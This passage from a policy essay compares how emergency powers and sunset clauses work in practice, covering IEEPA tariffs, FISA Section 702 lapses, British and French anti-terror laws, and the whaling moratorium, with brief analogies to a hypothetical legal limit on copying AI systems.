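Most of the emergencies now in force involve the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. Congress passed it to replace most peacetime uses of the 1917 trading law that Roosevelt used for the banks. Once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, IEEPA allows the government to block property and to "regulate" or "prohibit" certain imports. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the act does not specifically mention tariffs.

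No president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs before 2025. That year Trump relied on emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits to impose tariffs on imports from every trading partner. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the basic rate was 10 per cent, with rates of up to 25 per cent for Canada and Mexico and up to 145 per cent for some Chinese goods.

Democrats in the House prepared resolutions to end the emergencies, and the Act's deadlines should have brought them to a vote. In March 2025 the Republican leadership stopped those deadlines from running by adding a provision to an unrelated measure, according to Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025). Under the provision, the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for these resolutions, so the committee's 15 days could never run out. Democrats had disabled the same deadlines in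 2021 to protect the Covid-19 emergency. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, so a majority can always block a vote that a statute requires.

The manoeuvre worked for almost a year. In February 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend it until the end of July, but several Republicans refused, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House then voted 219–211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. PBS's *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (2026) calls the result largely symbolic. Trump could still veto a resolution, and the vote was well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

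Nine days later, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Congress had not stopped the tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA, but he ended them on the day of the ruling. The Court was deciding what a president may do during an emergency, so the emergencies themselves remained in force. In March Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year.

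The companies that sued had paid the tariffs, which gave them a reason and a right to go to court. AI companies could probably challenge a copy limit imposed by presidential emergency order, but a digital mind could not bring a case under present law. It is also unclear whether courts would strike down such a limit. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* notes that the ruling did not decide whether a president may use IEEPA for embargoes or quotas, and a copy limit is much more like a quota than a tariff.

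### Bills to reverse the default

Several bills would end an emergency unless Congress approves it. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2019, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas has sponsored later versions in the House. Senator Rand Paul's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024) is similar. Committees in both houses approved such bills in 2024 with support from both parties, but neither house held a final vote. Paul complained to Roll Call that each party likes the idea only when the other holds the presidency.

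Under Roy's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a president could still declare an emergency and act immediately. After 30 calendar days the emergency would lapse unless Congress had passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress could approve some of the requested powers and refuse others, and each yearly renewal would also need its approval. If Congress refused or failed to act, the president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Committees would have ten days to consider a resolution, and the bill would limit Senate debate, which a minority can normally use to delay a vote.

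This would reverse the effect of the veto, since a president cannot make Congress approve anything. It would also remove much of the benefit of stopping the clock, because an emergency would end if House leaders prevented a vote on it.

But the bill exempts emergencies that rely only on IEEPA powers, leaving those emergencies under the present rules. Presidents use IEEPA mainly for sanctions, and annual votes on dozens of sanctions programmes would take a lot of time. The exemption covers most of the emergencies now in force, apparently including the one over trade deficits. Roy's bill would therefore have helped in the dispute over the border wall but probably not in much of the dispute over tariffs.

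The executive objects to such limits because of the need for speed and the president's role in foreign affairs. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the government made a version of this argument in the tariff litigation and cited Nixon's temporary tariffs of the early 1970s as a precedent for decisive action. Speed alone is a weak objection, since the bill leaves the president free to act for 30 days. The stronger objections concern what happens afterwards. Congress might miss the deadline because of an unrelated budget fight, or because the opposition wanted the president to fail, and the president then couldn't make a second declaration even if the danger grew. A foreign government might also hold out in negotiations if it expected an emergency measure to lapse.

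The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills, expected Congress to approve most emergency declarations under the 2019 bill. The office also thought presidents might declare fewer emergencies or keep them in place for less time. Approval is plausible for hurricanes and wars, where most members agree that the danger is real. Congress would find it harder to agree on a copy limit if experts disagreed about whether AI systems were still dangerous.

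## The USA PATRIOT Act and Section 702: expiry dates and repeated renewal

American surveillance law already uses the default that the bills on presidential emergencies would introduce. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave many new surveillance powers an expiry date, and it has since voted more than a dozen times to postpone or remove those dates. It made most of the powers permanent in 2006, and three lapsed in March 2020. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a later and more important power, lapsed in June 2026, though surveillance under it continues. FISA is the 1978 law under which a special court that meets in secret approves surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

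### The sixteen provisions of 2001

George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, about six weeks after the 11 September attacks. Much of it was permanent, but 16 of its surveillance sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. The Congressional Research Service's list of these sections includes nationwide search warrants for electronic evidence, the seizure of voicemail under a warrant and the interception of computer trespassers' messages. It also includes a section on civil liability for privacy violations, so expiry would have removed a safeguard along with the powers.

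Congress missed the deadline and gave itself two short extensions, to 3 February and then 10 March 2006 (Doyle, 2006, *USA Patriot Act Sunset*). It then made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes the two that stayed temporary. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, for which the government did not have to specify in advance every phone or place it would monitor. Section 215 let the government obtain "any tangible thing" under a FISA court order and lowered the standard for getting that order. A third temporary power, added in 2004, covered "lone wolf" suspects, foreigners whom the government suspected of terrorism but could not link to a foreign group.

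The 2006 law also required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of several powers. The first audits, in 2007, revealed widespread misuse of national security letters, which let the FBI demand records without a judge's approval. The expiry date therefore led to some useful disclosure, even though most of the powers became permanent.

Congress extended the three remaining powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011, for periods ranging from two months to four years. The first extension was part of a defence spending law. Barack Obama was in France when the fourth passed, and had a machine in Washington sign it shortly before midnight.

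### The secret reading of Section 215

Few of the legislators who voted on Section 215 in those years knew how the government was using it. In May 2006, two months after Congress renewed the section, the FISA court approved its use to collect telephone records in bulk. Section 215 covered records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The government argued that a complete set of call records was relevant because analysts could find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching all of it. Under the court's orders, phone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of nearly all their customers' calls, including the numbers, times and durations but not the conversations. Judges renewed the orders about every 90 days.

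The government prepared classified explanations for members of Congress of how it was applying Section 215, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the explanation with the rest of the House, which included dozens of new members. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned that the public would be angry when it learned how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. Because of the expiry dates, Congress had to vote on the wording of Section 215 while most representatives did not know how the government was applying it.

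The public found out in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order to the phone company Verizon that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then investigated. Congress had created this five-member body in 2004 to check that counterterrorism policy respects privacy, but the board had no full-time chairman until a month before the leak.

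In its January 2014 report, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five board members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The other two disagreed, and valued the programme more highly as a way to rule out threats quickly. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It rejected the argument that Congress had approved the programme by renewing Section 215, because many members of Congress had not known about it.

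### The lapse of June 2015

Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. The House had voted 338–88 for the USA FREEDOM Act, which would end bulk collection, but Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew the section unchanged. He could have ignored the House bill if the power had been permanent, but he needed votes to renew it and did not have them. Senator Rand Paul blocked a short extension, and Section 215 and two other powers lapsed at midnight. On 2 June the Senate passed the House's bill by 67–32, and Obama signed it that evening.

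The Act restored the powers until December 2019 but banned bulk collection under them. After a six-month transition, phone companies kept the records themselves, and the NSA needed court approval to request those connected with a specific term, such as a phone number. The Act also required the government to publish significant FISA court opinions, at least in summary. This is the best American example of an expiry date that ended a restriction on liberty, but the restriction ended only after legislators had learned from a leak, an independent report and a court ruling what they were renewing.

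In 2018 the NSA deleted about three years of records collected under the replacement programme because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. It stopped the programme in early 2019, but the Trump administration still asked Congress that August to make the legal authority permanent. The Oversight Board later reported that the programme had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

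### The lapse of March 2020

A temporary spending law moved the next deadline to 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, but the House gave up after Donald Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, notes that the expiry was overlooked amid the pandemic legislation, although the government had for years called these powers critical.

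The expiry was also only partial. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the three powers remain available for investigations that existed before the expiry date. An FBI investigation into a terrorist organisation or a foreign spy service can run for decades, so agents may be able to use an expired power for a long time. The powers did end for investigations that began later, and Congress did not restore them when it next rewrote parts of FISA in 2024.

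### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 replaced a temporary law. After 2001 the Bush administration monitored international communications without FISA court approval, and it sought a legal basis for the monitoring when the press revealed it in 2005. Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007 and set it to expire after 180 days. The Act expired in February 2008, and Congress enacted Section 702 that July. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces this history and notes that Congress has set a new expiry date at every renewal.

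Under Section 702, intelligence agencies can make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification setting out procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, and the FISA court can approve it for up to 12 months. If an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. Much of the argument in Congress is about the FBI searching this data for Americans' communications without a warrant.

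| Law | Expiry date it set | Changes to Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created the power |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None of substance |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Rules for searching the data, some specific to the FBI |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter search rules, but wider definitions of what agencies can seek and from whom |

The 2012 renewal was close to a formality. The Senate passed it 73–23 three days before the deadline, after rejecting an amendment that would have required more information about how many Americans' messages the agencies collected. The next two renewals made more changes. In 2018 Congress required the government to adopt search procedures consistent with constitutional protections. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), the 2024 renewal made 56 changes, including compulsory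 training and extra checks on searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups. That year the House also rejected a warrant requirement on a 212–212 tie.

Some of the 2024 changes gave the government more power. Congress added international drug trafficking to the subjects of foreign intelligence and extended the duty to assist with surveillance to many businesses with access to communications equipment, though it exempted homes, restaurants and hotels. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the law now covers "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. Supporters of a power can use a renewal bill to expand it, much as lobbyists use sunset bills in Texas.

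The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law does not account for the whole fall, because the number had already halved by 2023 after the FBI changed its own procedures, perhaps partly because of the coming vote. Goitein warns that the FBI has not tracked all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The programme itself has grown from about 89,000 targets in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

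### The lapse of June 2026

Before the April 2026 deadline, House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and on the 18-month renewal that Trump had demanded, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Congress instead extended the law to 30 April. On that day it added six more weeks, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported a House vote of 261–111. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called such extensions "a regular ritual for the Hill".

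On 11 June the House voted down another extension, and Section 702 lapsed the following night. It was the first lapse since 2008, according to the campaign group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Privacy concerns were only part of the reason. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to back any extension while Pulte was due to hold the post. Trump also tied his support to an election bill. *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), a bulletin from the trade association ASA, reports both disputes.

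Collection continued after the lapse because, under the law, any order, authorisation or directive in force at the repeal "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The FISA court had approved new certifications on 17 March, about a month before the original deadline, so surveillance can go on until March 2027. Companies must still comply during the lapse. According to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), Yahoo refused to comply during the gap in 2008, but the court ordered it to, and a company that refuses now risks fines of at least $250,000 a day.

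Before the lapse, Judiciary Committee chairman Senator Chuck Grassley called it a "dangerous assumption" that the programme would run smoothly without the statute, News From The States reported. He and Intelligence Committee chairman Tom Cotton had also asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. If Congress does nothing and the certifications expire, FISA will generally require a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Many current targets probably would not meet that standard.

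The continuation clause prevents a sudden loss of intelligence and gives Congress time to debate reform without that threat. But it also weakens the deadline, because officials can obtain another year of authority shortly before the law expires, and legislators who know this have less reason to settle their differences on time. A limit on AI copying with such a clause could leave existing prohibitions in force long after the law expired, particularly if a regulator issued long-lasting orders in the law's final weeks.

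By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to revive Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, favours acting before then because he expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

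### The Oversight Board loses its quorum

Before the 2024 renewal, Congress had a detailed report on Section 702 from the Oversight Board. Three of the board's five members recommended requiring FISA court approval for searches for Americans' communications, but Congress declined to do so. In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board cannot vote to issue another such report without a quorum of three members.

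Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. They argued that members who feared dismissal for criticising the executive could not give Congress candid advice (FIPA, *Federal judge blocks Trump’s firing of two Democratic members*). In May 2025 a federal judge declared their removal unlawful (Bloomberg Government, *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed. In November 2026, James (2026) was still arguing for the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

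Vacancies had stopped the board from voting before, between January 2017 and October 2018, a period that included the 2018 renewal. A review body is a weak check if the government it reviews can dismiss its members or leave their seats empty.

### Did the deadlines produce scrutiny?

John Finn's *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) and John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) examine whether expiry dates in anti-terrorism laws lead to the careful reconsideration that supporters of such dates promise. The American record offers some support for that promise. Congress has generally changed Section 702 only when it had to renew it, and the PATRIOT Act's 2015 deadline helped the House end bulk collection over the objections of the Senate's leader.

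Expiry dates seem to have prompted little real scrutiny in the renewals of 2009 to 2012. Congress repeatedly renewed Section 215 while most members did not know how the government used it, and in 2012 it renewed Section 702 almost unchanged. The Section 215 renewals may even have done harm, because the government later cited them as evidence that Congress had approved bulk collection. Congress also has little chance to examine a power on its merits when it passes a short extension or renews the power as part of a larger bill.

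The difference seems to come mainly from what legislators knew before they voted. The 2015 deadline came after two years of public argument and a detailed finding that collecting phone records had achieved little. A deadline on a copy limit would be more useful if the regulator had to publish, well before the vote, how it interprets the law, which requests it has refused and what evidence of danger it has.

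A deadline may end a power for reasons that have little to do with whether the power is still needed. The 2020 lapse was due in large part to Trump's anger at the FBI, and the 2026 lapse to quarrels over an appointment and an election bill. In 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still warning that losing Section 702 would "significantly impair U.S. security", according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). A limit on AI copying could lapse because of a similar quarrel before anyone had verified that the AI systems were safe.

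## Northern Ireland, Britain and France: temporary laws replaced by permanent ones

Normalisation lets an emergency officially end while people remain subject to much the same rules. It happened in the United States when Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary sections permanent, and in Northern Ireland, Britain and France after each passed emergency laws against political violence with short expiry dates.

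### Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act

Northern Ireland got its own parliament in 1921, during a conflict that killed several hundred people there in two years. The Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act became law on 7 April 1922. According to Creative Centenaries' *Special Legislation Begins*, it was essentially a modified version of the Defence of the Realm Act, Britain's First World War emergency law. The minister of home affairs could impose curfews, ban meetings, take over buildings and forbid inquests, and could delegate these powers to any police officer. Courts could have men whipped for firearms offences. The minister could also add new regulations, and an act likely to harm public order could be an offence even if no regulation mentioned it.

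The *Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act (Northern Ireland), 1922*, reproduced by CAIN, was to last "for one year and no longer, unless Parliament otherwise determines". Northern Ireland's parliament extended it in November 1922 to the end of 1923, then renewed it every year until 1928. In 1928 it extended the Act for five years, and in 1933 it made it permanent. Unionists won 40 of the 52 seats in the lower house in 1921 and kept their majority for as long as the parliament existed, so the nationalist minority could never defeat a renewal. Either house could petition against a new regulation within 14 sitting days, but neither ever did, according to the encyclopedia entry *Special Powers Act*.

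Violence had fallen sharply long before 1933. The entry attributes this partly to the Act and partly to the civil war that broke out in the Irish Free State in 1922. *Regulating Northern Ireland* (Donohue, 1998) finds that the ministry first used the Act to restore order, but changed how it used the powers as violence declined, banning republican commemorations and newspapers and, in 1933, the display of the Irish tricolour. The historian Cormac Moore (2022) likewise concludes that the government applied the Act disproportionately against nationalists.

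The government interned 732 people without trial between 1922 and 1924, and used internment again in 1938–46, 1956–61 and from 1971, mostly during new campaigns by the Irish Republican Army (IRA). A permanent law let ministers respond to each campaign at once. The recurring danger is an argument for keeping the powers in reserve, but it does not justify banning flags and newspapers in quiet years.

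The courts did little to narrow the Act. In 1967 the minister banned "republican clubs" and any similar organisation, whatever its name. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the ban by three to two in 1969, although nobody had shown that the club in the case threatened public order.

By then, repealing the Act was a leading demand of the civil rights movement. Britain suspended the Northern Ireland parliament in 1972. The Northern Ireland (Emergency Provisions) Act 1973 repealed the earlier Act but kept detention without trial and let a single judge try serious offences without a jury. The 1973 Act was temporary, but Westminster renewed or replaced it for more than thirty years. Some trials still take place without a jury under a 2007 Act. Its provisions for these trials expire every two years unless Westminster renews them, which it has done repeatedly.

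### Britain's "temporary provisions"

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, presented an emergency bill the following week and called its powers "unprecedented in peacetime". The House of Commons approved the bill in principle without a recorded vote, and the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law on 29 November. It banned the IRA and let the home secretary exclude suspects from Great Britain. Police could hold a suspect for 48 hours, and the home secretary could extend this by five days without a judge's approval.

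The powers lasted six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament did so, and later replaced the Act three times:

| Act | Rule for ending the powers |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Lapse after six months unless renewed |
| 1976 | Lapse after a year unless renewed |
| 1984 | Lapse after a year unless renewed, and end after five years in any case |
| 1989 | Lapse after a year unless renewed, with no final limit |

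The final limit in the 1984 Act followed a review by Lord Jellicoe, a former Conservative minister. The limit mattered because Parliament could accept or reject a renewal order but not amend it, whereas a new Act had to pass through every stage of debate. Jellicoe also recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from the title because the words no longer seemed believable, but the government kept them. It removed the final limit in 1989.

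The sociologist Paddy Hillyard reported in *Suspect Community* (1993) that police in Great Britain had detained about 7,000 people under the Acts in connection with Northern Ireland by the end of 1991. The police released more than four in five of them without charge or any other action. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that holding suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain kept the power and declared an emergency exemption from that part of the Convention.

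For much of the 1980s and early 1990s, Labour voted against renewing the Acts. After it won power in 1997, it renewed the 1989 Act but let the power to exclude suspects lapse. It then passed the Terrorism Act 2000, which had no general expiry date and took full effect in February 2001. By then, the provisions Jenkins had introduced for six months had lasted in some form for 26 years.

### Control orders and the measures that replaced them

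Parliament soon began passing temporary terrorism laws again. After the September 2001 attacks, it allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if the suspects could not be deported. When the House of Lords debated renewing this power in 2003, only four members spoke, including the minister proposing renewal, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). In December 2004 the law lords ruled by eight to one that the power was incompatible with human rights, partly because it applied only to foreigners.

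The government replaced detention with control orders in March 2005. The home secretary could now impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors, and could impose them on British citizens as well. Parliament had to renew this power every year. Prospect reports that only 13 MPs attended the first renewal debate in 2006. Parliament kept renewing the power until it replaced it in December 2011.

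Terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs), which replaced control orders, were narrower. A TPIM could last no more than two years without evidence of new terrorism-related activity, and the home secretary could no longer force a suspect to move to another town. In 2015 Parliament restored forced relocation but raised the standard of proof. In 2021 it lowered the standard and let a TPIM last up to five years. Within a decade, Parliament had removed most of the improvements that ministers had used to distinguish TPIMs from control orders.

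Parliament also renews the TPIM powers less often. They lapse after five years unless ministers make, and both houses approve, an order continuing them for up to five more. A Commons committee debated the first such order for 32 minutes in 2016, according to Molloy's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*. The *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021* moved the end date to 13 December 2026.

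Ministers made a third order in November 2026, so the powers could run until December 2031. A month earlier, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) included an information paragraph on the draft order but did not list it among the measures deserving the House's special attention.

The government rarely uses TPIMs. Only two were in force on 30 November 2025, both against British citizens, and ministers had issued no new ones in the previous three months (Jarvis, *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures*, 2026). In 2023 Parliament created similar measures for people suspected of working for hostile states. Ministers had imposed none by March 2026 (Home Office, *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures*, 2026).

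Rare use can mean that officials are careful, but it also makes a power easier to renew because few people notice it. The effect on the people subjected to it can still be severe. An inquest found that TPIM restrictions had a substantial impact on Akhtar Uddin's mental state before his death in Wandsworth prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Prisoner With No Terror Convictions Died After 'Unintentionally Cruel' TPIM Treatment* (2026).

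### France's state of emergency

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. Officials could search homes without a judge's approval, confine people to their homes for up to 12 hours a day and ban demonstrations. The government could keep the emergency going for only 12 days on its own authority, and after that each extension needed an Act of Parliament.

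| Date of law | Length of extension | Vote in the National Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | Three months | 551–6 |
| 19 February 2016 | Three months | 212–31 |
| 20 May 2016 | Two months | 46–20 |
| 21 July 2016 | Six months | 489–26 |
| 19 December 2016 | To 15 July 2017 | 288–32 |
| 11 July 2017 | To 1 November 2017 | 137–13 |

By the third extension so few deputies were voting that the emergency seemed to be fading out. In July 2016 a parliamentary inquiry reported that the emergency had had a limited effect on security after its first weeks. On 14 July Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and a week later Parliament passed the longest extension so far. The emergency had not prevented the attack, but few politicians wanted to be responsible for ending it so soon afterwards.

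Officials also used the powers against people with no connection to terrorism. In November 2015 they put 24 climate activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, allowed it. Amnesty International counted 639 orders keeping individuals away from protests between November 2015 and May 2017, most aimed at opponents of a labour law.

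Emmanuel Macron, who became president in May 2017, had promised to end the emergency. His government did so on 1 November, two days after he signed a law that made several of the emergency powers part of ordinary law. The National Assembly had approved it by 415 votes to 127. Under it, officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, search homes, close places of worship and set up security zones around events. Parliament set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020 because the law was controversial.

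As that date approached, the government said the pandemic had left too little time for a proper debate, and Parliament moved the expiry date to 31 July 2021. A law of 30 July 2021 then made the powers permanent, one day before they would have lapsed. They had begun as a 12-day emergency, and the expiry date added later had kept them from becoming permanent for less than four years.

### What changed when the powers became ordinary law

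Ministers in both countries replied that permanent law was an improvement because it gave judges a larger role and set narrower terms. They were partly right. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, police had to ask a judge before holding a suspect beyond 48 hours, and Britain could give up its exemption from the Convention. Parliament also debated the Act for seven months, whereas it had passed the 1974 Act within two days.

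France's 2017 law required a judge to approve a search in advance. It replaced confinement at home with an order to stay within an area at least as large as the suspect's town, for at most 12 months in total. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's approval during the two-year emergency, but searches numbered in the low hundreds at most in the first two years of the new law. The state intruded on people much less under the new law, even if that was partly because there were fewer attacks.

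Judges have also blocked some later expansions. In 2021 France's Constitutional Council struck down a plan to let restrictions on released terrorism convicts last two years. But *Permanent Emergency* reports that French courts applied weaker scrutiny than the Conseil d'État had said they should in nearly half of the measures examined. Courts can review temporary powers too, as the law lords did when they ruled against indefinite detention under a power with an expiry date.

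Britain raised the maximum detention before charge from seven days in 2000 to 14 in 2004 and 28 in 2006. Tony Blair's government had asked for 90, which the Commons rejected by 322 votes to 291. Parliament attached a yearly expiry to the 28-day limit, and in January 2011 a new coalition government let it lapse, so the maximum returned to 14 days. Police had held nobody for longer than 14 days since 2007.

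The power in section 44 of the 2000 Act to stop and search people without suspicion took longer to end. Each authorisation could last only 28 days, but police renewed the one covering all of London continuously from 2001, at first in secret. In the year to March 2010, police in Great Britain used the power on about 101,000 people and arrested none of them for terrorism. It ended after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in 2010, and Parliament replaced it with a much tighter power in 2012. The comparison with 28-day detention is imperfect because the coalition disliked both powers, but it could end the longer detention just by letting it lapse.

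The broad definition of terrorism in the 2000 Act has had larger effects. It includes serious damage to property for a political cause, and the home secretary can indefinitely ban any organisation involved in terrorism. In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action, a protest group whose members had damaged military aircraft. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025 (accessible)* (2026) records 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in 2025, compared with 250 the year before, and links 2,779 of them to support for the group. That is more than at the peak of the Northern Ireland conflict, according to The Irish Times' *‘It’s absurd’* (2026).

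The High Court quashed the ban, but five judges of the Court of Appeal overturned its decision in June 2026. They held that the lower court had misjudged both the home secretary's policy and how to balance the ban against free expression and assembly (Metzer, 2026, *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription*). The legal commentator David Allen Green concluded that an already broad law now came with broad ministerial powers (*What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*). Supporters of the ban can reply that the group had caused serious damage and that a court had considered the objections. But Parliament has no regular vote on the 2000 Act, whereas in 1974 a minister had to justify the powers to Parliament again within six months.

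The evidence from both countries supports the governments' reply more strongly for the moment when a power becomes permanent than for the years that follow. Permanent laws brought real safeguards at first, but later governments could widen the powers or find new uses for them without having to show that the original danger remained.

A limit on AI copying could become permanent in the same way. A legislature might let a temporary ban expire and on the same day pass a licensing law that allows little more copying than the ban did. Digital minds would have no vote on the new law, whereas nationalists in Northern Ireland at least had seats in the parliament that kept renewing the Special Powers Act.

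## The whaling moratorium: a scientific condition met and a ban that stayed

In 1986, the International Whaling Commission began a ban on commercial whaling that many of its members described at the time as a pause. By the early 1990s, its scientists had worked out how many whales people could safely catch, but the ban is still in force. Unlike the emergency laws in Britain and France, it has never had an expiry date, so nobody has had to vote to keep it.

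### The decision of 1982

Governments created the Commission under a 1946 treaty to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. For decades the Commission did this badly. Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The treaty's binding rules, including catch limits, are in an annex called the Schedule. Members can change the Schedule by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions.

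A United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a moratorium in 1972, and the Commission adopted one in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. Paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. It also committed the Commission to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990, and then to "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits".

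This was a review clause with a deadline. Members had to consider other catch limits, but no scientific finding would oblige them to adopt any. California's legislators, by contrast, had tied their 1976 ban on new reactors to a specific finding. The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) says only that the wording "implied" that better science might allow catches from some stocks.

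A government that formally objects to a change in the Schedule is not bound by it. Norway objected and kept its objection. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection under American pressure and then hunted whales under a treaty exception for scientific research.

### How the Revised Management Procedure sets a catch limit

The Commission's earlier method required information about whale stocks that scientists could not reliably supply. The Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. According to McHugh's thesis on the procedure, it uses records of past catches and estimates of current whale numbers. Each estimate has a margin of error, and most come from surveys in which observers on ships count whales along planned routes.

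The central part of the procedure is the Catch Limit Algorithm. If a stock is below 54 per cent of its size before whaling began, its catch limit is zero. Above that level, the yearly limit is:

catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

P is the number of whales now, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and μ measures how productive the stock is. For 10,000 whales at 80 per cent of their original number, with μ at 2 per cent, the formula gives 3 × 0.02 × 0.26 × 10,000, or 156 whales a year. If the same 10,000 whales were 60 per cent of the original stock, it would give 36.

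Nobody knows D or μ exactly, so the algorithm calculates a catch limit for each of a wide range of possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the data. It ranks these limits and takes the one at about the 41st percentile, a little below the middle. When surveys are poor, many of the plausible values put the stock below 54 per cent, where the limit is zero, and this lowers the final figure. Whalers therefore have a reason to pay for better surveys. If nobody surveys a stock for eight years, its limit starts to fall by a fifth of the original figure each year until it reaches zero.

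Scientists tested the method on simulated whale populations, because a proper test on real whales would take about a century and might destroy the stock. They knew the true number of simulated whales but gave the method only survey results full of errors. The method set a catch limit, the scientists removed that many whales from the simulation, and they repeated the process. *Improvement of fishery-management advice through simulation testing of harvest algorithms* explains that researchers judge such methods on conservation, the size of the catch and the stability of the limits, and adjust the methods until the balance is acceptable.

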